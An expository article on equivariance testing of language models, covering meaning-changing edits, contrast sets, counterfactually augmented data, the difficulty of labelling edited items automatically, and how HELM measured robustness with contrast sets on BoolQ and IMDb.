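# Equivariance testing of language models: checking that the answer changes when the meaning of the question changes

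## What an equivariance test checks and how it differs from an invariance test

An equivariance test checks whether a language model's answer changes when the meaning of the question changes. The tester edits a question with a known answer slightly, so that a different answer becomes correct, and sees whether the model switches to that answer. In the better-known invariance test, the edit is something like a typo or a paraphrase, and the model's answer should stay the same. Researchers have run far more invariance tests. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) say this is because most people working on text adopted image recognition's narrow idea of robustness, in which a model is robust if its answer stays the same under small changes.

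### One question in three versions

A football report can illustrate both tests. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) generated thousands of fictitious match reports from templates and asked reading-comprehension models questions about them. The example below simplifies one of their examples and adds a paraphrase. The question is always who scored the farthest goal.

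| Version | Passage | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Naomi Daniel curled in a goal from 26 metres. Then Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. | Naomi Daniel |
| Paraphrased | Naomi Daniel found the net with a curling shot from 26 metres. Then Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. | Naomi Daniel |
| Changed | Naomi Daniel almost curled in a goal from 26 metres. Then Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. | Amanda Collins |

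An edit is a small, deliberate change to an input (many papers say "perturbation"). The paraphrase is a meaning-preserving edit because the correct answer stays the same. Adding "almost" is a meaning-changing edit because Daniel no longer scores her goal, so Collins now has the farthest one. The original item is the passage and question before the edit, the edited item is the version after it, and together they form a pair. The old answer is Naomi Daniel, and the new answer is Amanda Collins.

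A model could get the original and the paraphrase right without reading much of either. Schlegel and colleagues describe one such shortcut, picking whichever name is next to the word "goal" and the biggest number. That shortcut gives Naomi Daniel in all three rows, which is wrong only in the row with "almost". A model's old-answer rate is the share of edited items on which it still gives the old answer, and its pair consistency is the share of pairs in which it gets both members right.

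A model might also fail the third row because it cannot compare distances at all. To rule that out, a tester can create a control item by deleting Daniel's sentence, which removes the word "almost". The correct answer is again Amanda Collins. A model that passes the control item but fails the edited one could compare distances and missed "almost".

### The two tests in symbols

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an original item x, y for the correct answer to x, and x′ for the edited item.

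- Invariance test: x′ keeps the meaning of x. The model passes if f(x′) = f(x).
- Equivariance test: the edit moves the correct answer from y to a different answer y′. The model passes if f(x′) = y′.

An invariance test compares the model with itself, so it is useful where correct answers are hard to come by. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight current models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added things that should make no difference, such as an unrelated story or an old chat history, and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones, which they could do without deciding what the right list was. The number of features often changed, while their content stayed much the same. None of these edits changes what is morally at stake, so the experiment could not detect a model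 that overlooks such a change. An equivariance test could, but somebody would first have to supply y′, the correct answer for the edited case.

The word "equivariance" comes from mathematics, where it has a stricter meaning. Slide a triangle three centimetres to the right. Its area stays the same, so area is invariant under sliding. Its centre moves three centimetres to the right as well, so the centre is equivariant: it changes in step with the triangle. In general a function f is equivariant if

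f(g·x) = g′·f(x)

where g is a transformation of the input and g′ the matching transformation of the output. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, brought this condition to the design of image networks. Shifting an image and then running it through a convolutional layer gives the same result as running it through first and shifting the output. They also require that the transformations compose, so that doing h and then g has the same effect as the single combined transformation gh. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing.

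Testers of language models keep the idea that the output changes with the input, but drop nearly everything else. In particular, there is usually no general rule g′ for how the answer changes. Adding "almost" before Daniel's goal changes the answer from Daniel to Collins, but adding it before Collins's goal leaves the answer unchanged. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives a similar case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If a sentence says that the weather is great and that we should go out and have fun, it follows that we should have some outdoor activities. This still follows when "great" is changed to "bad". The effect of an edit depends on the whole item, so the tester has to specify y′ for each item. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran into this difficulty in *Holistic Evaluation of Language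 Models*, which presents the two tests side by side for language models.

The looser use of "equivariance" also changes how it relates to invariance. In mathematics, every invariant function is equivariant. In testing, the two are complements, because an invariance test requires the answer to the changed question, y′, to equal the original answer, y, while an equivariance test requires it to differ.

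### Why a model has to pass both

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test, because no edit can change its answer, but it is useless. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this classifier as their limiting case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude that robustness involves at least three quantities (accuracy, sensitivity and invariance), whereas the usual discussion only weighs accuracy against robustness.

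A yes-or-no model that flips its answer whenever a single word changes would flip even after a typo, yet it could look responsive to meaning. If it answered the original question correctly, it would also be right after any one-word edit that reverses the correct answer. With more than two possible answers, such a model would mostly change to wrong ones, which is why an equivariance test requires the new answer y′ rather than just any change.

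| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving edit | Passes the invariance test | Error: changes when it should not |
| Meaning-changing edit | Error: stays put when it should change | Passes the equivariance test, if it changes to the new answer |

Chen and colleagues call a model "fickle" if it changes its answer too easily and "obstinate" if it keeps its answer when it should change it. Others call these errors over-sensitivity and over-stability. The Chinese reading-comprehension dataset *DuReader_robust* (2020) has a separate test subset for each, and baseline models of the time showed a noticeably larger drop in performance on the over-stability subset.

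Models can make both errors with the same kind of edit. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. When they replaced a person's name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, but it changed in 11.8% of cases for BERT and 9.4% for RoBERTa. When they replaced the name in only one question, the two were no longer duplicates, but BERT still labeled them duplicates in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. These models are old and their error rates don't describe current ones, but someone who had run only the first test would have greatly overestimated them.

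### How training for invariance can cause the other error

It would be convenient if one could fix the two errors one at a time. Work on image classifiers suggests otherwise.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, first showed how much an image can change without changing an ordinary network's output. They built a network that runs backwards as well as forwards. They combined the final class scores from one image with all the remaining internal information from another, then ran the combination in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes. An attack on a standard network, which cannot run backwards, revealed the same failure.

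The further claim that training for invariance makes this worse is based on an argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Defenders of image classifiers train a model to give the same answer for every image within some distance ε of a known one. Distance is measured crudely, for example by the number of pixels that differ. Let ε* be the distance from the known image to the nearest image that people would label differently.

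- If ε is no larger than ε*, some harmless changes lie further out than ε (a slight rotation alters a lot of pixels), and these can still throw the model off.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the model has learned to ignore a change that matters.

Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while an overly invariant model still classifies it as a 3. They prove that building a distance measure that avoids the dilemma is as hard as solving the original task. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, so anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

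They also tested the prediction on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made small changes to images, kept the images that people now labelled differently, and compared the models' labels with the people's. On edits that changed only a few pixels, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, while five networks with defences against small changes agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. One network had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any change up to a set size. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that size, and the network agreed with people on 12% of them. The proof was still correct, but it covered agreement with the original labels rather than the labels people gave after the edits.

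This could carry over to text, because methods that make text models robust often treat a word as interchangeable with its neighbours in an embedding space, where words used in similar contexts sit close together. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that "good" and "bad" can be neighbours because people use them in the same kinds of sentences. A model that learns to ignore swaps between neighbours could therefore learn to ignore a reversal of meaning.

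Chen and colleagues looked for the effect directly, again with BERT and RoBERTa. They trained both models on natural language inference with SAFER, a method that randomly swaps in synonyms during training. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should leave the answer the same, and antonyms, which should change it. For BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% before SAFER training to 11% after it, while that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

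The trade-off does appear in text, but it seems to come from training on only one kind of edit, and it looks avoidable. A different robustness method, A2T, reduced synonym failures to about 20% and changed antonym failures by no more than a percentage point. The researchers' own method trains the model to keep an original sentence close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. It lowered both error rates, with antonym failures falling to between 33% and 39% and synonym failures to between 26% and 28%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

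Some of the recorded antonym failures are probably correct answers, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the right answer, as the weather example showed. The models tested were also small classifiers, each trained for a single task. The results make it reasonable to worry that training a 2026 chat model to ignore rewordings could make it miss real changes in meaning, but they are not evidence that this has happened.

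### What the literature calls these things

Anyone searching for equivariance tests will mostly find them under other names.

A contrast set is an original test item together with close variants, written by people, most of which have a different correct answer. The term comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One of their examples starts with a true statement about a photograph, that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face. Changing the statement to describe cats, three dogs or differently coloured dogs makes it false. They recommend writing the variants without looking at any model's output, so that the set doesn't focus on one model's weaknesses. They also warn that although failing a contrast set shows that a model makes mistakes on items close to the original, passing proves little, because nobody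 can write every possible variant.

Counterfactually augmented data is much the same material as equivariance tests use, except that people also train on it. The name comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). In one comparison in that paper, a classifier trained on 8,300 ordinary inference items scored 44.6% on items whose first sentence people had rewritten to change the answer. Training on a set of the same size that included rewritten items raised that score to 64.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary items from 77.8% to 73.5%.

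Schlegel and colleagues call a meaning-changing edit a "semantics-altering modification". Their edits insert one to four words, such as "almost", "couldn't", "was prevented from" or "lacked the nerve to".

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the testing toolkit CheckList, which *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) still lists among the tools for testing large language models. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple questions with known answers, aimed at one skill. An invariance test applies an edit that should leave the output unchanged. A directional expectation test applies an edit that should push the output in a known direction. People tend to equate this last type with equivariance.

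Only some directional tests are equivariance tests, namely those where the edit determines the new answer. For example, when "England" becomes "Turkey" in one of two duplicate questions about population, the pair stops being duplicates. Other directional tests only limit how the answer may change. One adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline, and a sentiment model fails only if its score becomes more positive by more than 0.1. One commercial system failed this test 34.6% of the time, but a model that gives every tweet the same score would pass.

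The image papers use the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for cases where the model's output stays the same when it should change. The term is misleading because these cases are failures of equivariance.

Some papers cause the opposite confusion by using "equivariance" for edits that leave the problem the same. In *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in masked text in a flexible order. They rotated Sudoku boards, renamed variables in mathematics problems and swapped independent lines of code. A rotated board has a rotated solution, so the condition f(g·x) = g′·f(x) applies exactly, and "equivariance" is correct in its original mathematical sense. But the task is unchanged, so the experiment measures whether a model that can solve a problem still solves it after its form changes, and often it does not. On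 the hardest Sudoku setting, three of the models each solved about 99% of positions in at least one orientation but between 13% and 24% in all eight. By the definitions above, that is a failure of invariance. Hong and colleagues also note that a model can be perfectly equivariant in their sense and consistently wrong, which cannot happen to a model that passes a test requiring f(x′) = y′.

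## Why edits that change the answer are hard to generate automatically

A program can turn one question with a known answer into thousands of invariance tests by adding typos, swapping in synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back. Every version keeps the original answer. When an edit changes the meaning, the old answer no longer applies, and someone has to solve the edited question to find the new one. For this reason, Liang and colleagues gave up on a general procedure and used existing contrast sets. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also blame this difficulty for how few researchers had gone beyond invariance by 2022.

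### What a usable edit must satisfy

- **It is small.** If the model fails, the tester can then blame the edit rather than some other difference. Gardner and colleagues add that a small edit keeps the superficial cues of the original, so a model that relies on those cues will still give the old answer and expose itself.
- **It reads naturally.** Otherwise the model may be reacting to odd wording.
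- **It changes the correct answer.**
- **It leaves exactly one correct answer.**
- **The tester knows that answer.**

People can follow a list like this. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced an adjective or a star rating. Others made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", which would be hard to write as a general rule. Even so, the researchers rejected about 2% of the revised reviews, either as spam or because the verdict had not changed. They also discarded about 9% of their natural language inference data after other workers checked the new labels.

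This example shows how an edit can go wrong. The passage is "Ana ran the race in 50 minutes, Ben in 54 minutes and Carl in 58 minutes. Carl came last." The question is who won, and the old answer is Ana. Each edit below replaces only "50 minutes".

| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | Usable: Ben won |
| 52 minutes | The answer is unchanged: Ana still won |
| 54 minutes | Ana and Ben tie, so either name is defensible |
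| her best time of the year | Unanswerable: Ana may or may not have beaten Ben |
| 60 minutes | Ben won, but Ana now came last, which contradicts the second sentence |

All five edits are small and read naturally. A program that replaced times at random would produce both good and bad edits, and it could not tell them apart without working out the finishing order, which is the skill under test.

Bad edits also distort the score by counting correct answers as failures. "Ana" is still correct after the edit to "52 minutes", but it would be marked wrong, like the correct answers to antonym swaps that changed nothing. A model would also lose a point for correctly replying that the passage doesn't give enough information after the edit to "her best time of the year".

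### The circularity

The obvious remedy is to have a language model label the edited questions. Gardner and colleagues saw the problem with this in 2020. In most cases, they wrote, an automated method for changing the answer presupposes "a model that can already perform the intended task". The argument runs as follows:

1. To score an edited item, the tester needs its new answer.
2. To find that answer automatically, a model has to solve the edited item.
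3. If the model does this reliably, it would pass the test itself, and so probably would other models of similar ability. The test then has little left to find.
4. If it does not, some of the labels are wrong, and they are most likely to be wrong on the items that models find hard.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska include the same requirement in a definition. Their tests assume an "Oracle", an idealised solver that is always right and rejects any text that doesn't fit the task. They say that people serve as the Oracle in practice.

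The fourth step can distort the test in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the labelling model overlooks the change from 50 to 56 minutes and labels the item "Ana". A tested model that makes the same mistake is then marked correct. If the tester keeps only edits that change the labelling model's answer, the item is dropped instead, and the finished test contains no edits of the kind the labelling model overlooks.

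There is good evidence that models label badly where they cannot solve the task. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with answers and grade the responses of six models. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Language models then had to pick the correct one of two responses, and the researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared the responses with its own answer, kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, kappa was 0.83 when it was given an answer written by a person. GPT-4o could therefore compare answers well enough when it had a correct one to compare with. Newer models can answer more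 of these questions, so the problem is smaller on this material but remains on harder material.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that bad labels can reverse a ranking of models. This can happen, for example, when each question has two possible answers, the labelling model is right on 80% of the questions, and the models under test are right on all of those and some of the rest.

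- A model with a true accuracy of 90% disagrees with the labels on the 10% of questions where it is right and the labelling model is wrong. It scores 90%.
- A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label. It scores 80%.

Better models get lower scores, though the pattern is less regular among real models. The researchers used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of a standard knowledge test correctly, to label that test. When they scored ten leading models from 2024 against those labels, the ranking was badly out of order.

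A tester could obtain true answers for a small sample, measure how far the model's labels are off on average, and correct for that. But Dorner and colleagues show that if the labelling model is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can cut the number of true answers needed by more than half, however many model-generated labels the tester adds.

### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

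A writer can choose the new answer first and then edit the passage to fit it. To make Ben the winner, for example, the writer can choose a time for Ana between 54 and 58 minutes and write it into the passage. This takes less work than reading an unfamiliar passage and deciding who won, because the writer already knows the outcome. The second step of the argument applies only when the question comes first and somebody then has to find the answer.

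Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, used this trick for information extraction, which means turning a text into a structured list of the facts it states. Language models of the time could not do this satisfactorily, so the researchers reversed the task by giving a model a list of facts and having it write a matching text. They produced 1.8 million examples, which were of higher quality than existing datasets in a human evaluation. Small models trained on these examples beat the previous best models of the same size by a wide margin. The circularity argument, taken strictly, would rule out this result, because the model that produced the good examples could not solve the task itself.

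Another way is to build a hard question out of easy parts. *AgentSynth* (2025) generates long computer tasks by chaining short steps that a model has already carried out, so each task comes with its solution. For tasks of about 20 to 30 actions, this gave a working solution 52% of the time, compared with 11% when the same model wrote the whole task in one go. The two methods did about equally well on the easiest tasks (65% and 64%), so the advantage comes from not having to solve a hard problem all at once.

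Checking an answer can also take less work than finding one. A program can sort three finishing times, run a piece of code or substitute a number back into an equation. People can check too, and Krumdick and colleagues found that this gets most of the benefit of writing the answers by hand. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference answer, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people confirmed them, and 0.69 with answers written by people. Model-written answers do need this check. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 questions they took from the existing benchmark, and 15 of those answers were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

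Finally, a strong model can label questions for a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only in this situation, which doesn't help someone testing the strongest model available.

I therefore think the circularity limits only one method, in which a program edits the question and a model of similar ability then finds the answer.

### A clinical study of models writing the edits

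Starting from the answer gets harder when the result also has to be a small edit to an existing question. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this in a study from September 2026. They gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The procedure for each question was:

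1. The model answers the question.
2. The first option that differs from its answer becomes the target.
3. The model makes the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and rewrites the question.
4. The model answers the rewritten question.

An attempt was valid if the edit changed the model's answer to the target and was plausible and limited in scope. One valid attempt concerned the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The correct dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units and the target was 3,000, so the model doubled the patient's weight. In an invalid attempt, a model had to change which biopsy finding was most specific for a patient's bowel disease, and it changed the patient's sex from male to female. The automatic judge gave this edit the highest score for realism, but the answer did not change.

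Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. The other 672 failed as follows:

| Failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer did not move to the target | 385 | 57.3% |
| The edit changed too much | 175 | 26.0% |
| The model restated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts | 104 | 15.5% |
| The output was unreadable | 8 | 1.2% |

A model could answer the questions well and still edit them badly. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of them correctly but made valid edits in only 10.0% of attempts. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, did best on both measures, with 87.1% correct answers and 63.3% valid edits.

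These figures are a weaker measure of edit quality than they seem. No clinician took part. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged the plausibility of 837 attempts, and MedGemma judged the other 63. More importantly, an edit counted as "valid" if the model's own answer changed, whether or not the medically correct answer did. Suppose a model doubles the patient's weight and then still answers 1,500 units. The edit is sound, and the unchanged answer is the kind of error an equivariance test should catch, but this study would record a failed edit. The most common type of failure therefore includes both bad edits and good edits that the model failed to respond to, and nobody has separated them.

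The target answers may also have made the task harder. One option in the heparin question was that the dose cannot be calculated because the bioavailability is unknown, and it is hard to see what small change to the patient's details would make that correct. A tester who could choose the target would avoid such cases. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest available in September 2026.

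*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern of changing too little or too much. The researchers had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. There were few enough features to test every combination on each model and find the smallest change that would flip its answer. The researchers then asked the models to propose changes themselves. When the size of the change was unrestricted, 97.1% of the models' edits on the income questions flipped the answer, but many were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, chose the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When the instructions demanded the smallest possible edit, the share that flipped the answer fell to 36.3%. This experiment also concerns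 what the models would predict rather than what is true, but it suggests that the first and third requirements on the list, a small edit and a changed answer, conflict when a model writes the edit.

Sound medical edits are possible in large numbers. *MedEinst* (2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient cases derived from DDXPlus, an existing dataset of cases with known diagnoses. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs against criteria including plausibility, appropriate diagnoses and minimal edits, and 96.1% met the standard. That figure is not directly comparable with the 25.3%, which describes raw attempts rather than a dataset prepared for release. But the physicians' review is better evidence of whether the edits are sound, because the physicians judged the cases themselves.

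### Four ways round the difficulty

Testers get round the problem in four main ways, sometimes in combination.

| Approach | Where the new answer comes from | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People write the edits | The writer supplies it | Time and money. Gardner and colleagues needed about a person-week per 1,000 items. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, $10,778 in all. Specialist material is slower: each question and answer took the experts of Krumdick and colleagues about an hour. |
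| A program computes the answer | A rule or formula, applied to the edited values | Very little per item, but the method works only where such a rule exists, and text generated from templates tends to be formulaic. |
| A model writes the edits and others check them | The model proposes it, and people, programs or other models confirm it | Writing is cheap, but expert checking is slow, and a model that checks may share the writer's mistakes. |
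| The tester uses only the old answer | Nobody supplies it; the model fails if it repeats the old answer | A model that switches to another wrong answer passes, and someone still has to make sure that the old answer has become wrong. |

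## Edits written by people: contrast sets and their use in HELM

The most direct way to get a meaning-changing edit with a trustworthy new answer is to have a person write it. Kaushik and colleagues hired crowd workers to do this in 2019. A year later, Gardner and colleagues had specialists write the edits, and HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford, includes some of them.

### Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by crowd workers

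For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, a standard collection of positive and negative reviews. Two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each rewrote every review to flip its verdict, taking about five minutes per rewrite. After discarding the bad rewrites, the researchers picked one at random for each review, which left 2,440 pairs.

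They also took 2,500 items from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. An SNLI item has a premise, which describes a scene, and a hypothesis, which follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Workers rewrote only the premise in one task and only the hypothesis in another. In each task they wrote one version for each of the item's two other labels, taking about four minutes per sentence. Three other workers then checked every label, and the researchers settled disagreements. This produced 9,064 edited items, four for each original that passed the checks.

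The researchers then trained classifiers on one version of the reviews and tested them on the other. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on rewrites | BERT on originals | BERT on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
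| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The SVM did badly when it was trained on one version of the reviews and tested on the other, because it had learned from words that have nothing to do with the verdict. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Workers had no reason to change these words when they reversed a verdict, so a rewritten review of a bad horror film is positive but still contains "horror". When a classifier is trained on both versions, the word appears equally often with each verdict, so the classifier stops relying on it. BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of other text, lost much less accuracy than the SVM when trained on one version and tested on the other.

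The inference items are a clearer example. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It still labeled 69% of the original items correctly, about twice the score for always choosing the most common label, because the wording of a hypothesis often indicates the label. Its accuracy was 15.4% on the items with rewritten premises.

That figure is almost exactly what one would predict. The hypothesis has not changed, so the classifier repeats its earlier answer on both edited versions. Where that answer was right (69% of items), it is now wrong on both. Where it was wrong (31%), it matches one of the two new labels and is right half the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 15.5%. The edits revealed that a classifier could score 69% on an ordinary test set while ignoring half of every question.

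### What contrast sets add

Gardner and colleagues trace such failures to gaps in the test sets. An ordinary test set is drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, so both reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. In SNLI, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in items where the hypothesis follows from the premise. In DROP, a dataset of numerical questions about passages, 2 is the most common answer to "How many" questions, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. A model can learn these patterns in training and use them to answer test questions. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the new data would have the same gaps.

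Nobody can fill all the gaps, so they propose filling the area around selected test items. Their definition starts from an original item x, a distance d between inputs and a small limit ε. The local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

that is, every input x′ closer to x than ε, together with its correct answer y′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which y′ differs from the answer to x. A model passes the contrast set if f(x′) = y′ for every member. The share of contrast sets that it passes, with the original item counted as a member, is its contrast consistency, which is pair consistency extended to sets of any size.

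Nobody has a satisfactory distance function d for text, so Gardner and colleagues leave it to experts to judge which edits are small and which to write. The formula explains the purpose of a contrast set but does not determine its contents, so two experts could write quite different sets for the same item.

One of their edits changes a sentence from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news articles. The sentence says that a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut, so the picking came first. Replacing "once" with "before" puts the progression first. Another edit in the same set moves the "once" clause to the front of the sentence. This changes the order in which the events are mentioned but not the order in which they happened, so the answer stays the same. Contrast sets can therefore include edits that don't change the answer, which matters for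 HELM below.

The writers were language researchers who knew the datasets well, usually because they had built them. Gardner and colleagues prefer such researchers to crowd workers because it is hard to explain to an outsider what a dataset is supposed to test. They recommend that writers first list the relevant skills, then choose test items and edit them according to the list. Checking varied by dataset. A second person verified the edits for BoolQ, and two people besides the writer judged each new label for PERSPECTRUM.

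The time per edit varied even more. Changing a sentence about a photograph took about thirty seconds, and finding a replacement photograph took about two minutes. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes each. Edits for grammatical parsing took ten to fifteen minutes each, because few sentences could be changed in the required way and the writer then had to redo part of the annotation.

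### Results on the ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time. The scores are percentages on each dataset's usual metric.

| Dataset | Task | Edited items | Original score | Score on edits | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Numerical questions about a passage | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about how long or how often things happen | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
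| UD English | Which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a passage refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
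| MATRES | Which of two events came first | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | Whether a film review is positive | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument is for or against a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

Every score fell, by 5 to 26 points. The datasets are hard to compare, partly because some contrast sets contain one edited item and others several. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021), which covers questions about images, a model's accuracy stayed about the same as the sets grew, while its consistency dropped fast.

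The edited items might have been harder or badly labelled. To check, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (against 9.6 for the model), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Difficulty or bad labels could therefore explain a fair part of the model's fall on Quoref but very little of it on IMDb. The researchers did not run this check on the six other datasets.

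The parsing result shows most clearly what the model was doing wrong. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". There are only two sensible choices, so a parser that guessed at random would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time. The parser tested did so 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it consistently favored one word or the other and almost never switched in response to the rest of the phrase. On a standard test of English parsing, the same type of parser scored 95.7%.

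Who writes the edits also seems to matter. The specialists edited the same film reviews as the crowd workers of Kaushik and colleagues. BERT's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on the specialists' versions, while another BERT classifier's score fell from 93.2% to 88.3% on the crowd workers' versions. These results come from two different papers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the specialists wrote harder edits.

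### Two of HELM's sixteen core scenarios

Liang and colleagues published HELM in 2022 to compare language models under the same conditions, on accuracy and other measures. Its core has 16 scenarios, each roughly a dataset with a task attached. Liang and colleagues tested invariance on 14 of them, using edits such as misspellings and changed capitalisation. They tested equivariance with existing contrast sets, which limited them to BoolQ and IMDb, the only two of Gardner's ten datasets among the 16 scenarios.

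HELM also dropped every edit that left the correct answer unchanged, including some in the BoolQ sets, because these edits cannot test whether a model responds to a change in the correct answer. A typical edit that qualified changes "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" to ask whether he ever played in one, which changes the answer from no to yes.

HELM scores robustness by the worst case. If an item has versions x₀, x₁, …, xₖ with correct answers y₀, y₁, …, yₖ, the model's score on the item is

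min over i of s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One wrong answer on any version brings the whole item down to 0. The overall score is the average over items. For right-or-wrong questions this works in the same way as contrast consistency.

Averaging over the versions would hide the failure that the test is meant to find. Consider a model that answers "yes" to everything. On a yes-or-no question and its reversal it is right exactly once, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing. Its worst-case score is 0%. Some of the models came close to this:

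- On IMDb, a small OpenAI model called babbage had an accuracy of 52% and a worst-case score of 8.6%. Tossing a coin for each review would have given about 25%, so babbage must often have given both versions the same verdict.
- On BoolQ, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 55% and a worst-case score of 3.6%. The pattern looks the same, but some BoolQ sets contain several edited questions, which lowers the score that guessing would get as well.

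Stronger models' scores also dropped. GLM, which has 130 billion parameters, was the most accurate model on IMDb at 95.6%, but its score fell to 86.9% with the contrast sets. Misspellings and other meaning-preserving edits had lowered its score by only 1.7 points. Liang and colleagues take this to suggest that testing with automatic edits may underestimate how fragile models are.

### Why the measure disappeared from HELM

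Stanford CRFM left edited items out of *HELM Lite* (2023), its successor to HELM for general capabilities. The centre explained that HELM's robustness and fairness scores, "at least the simple ones", had been closely correlated with accuracy and so added little.

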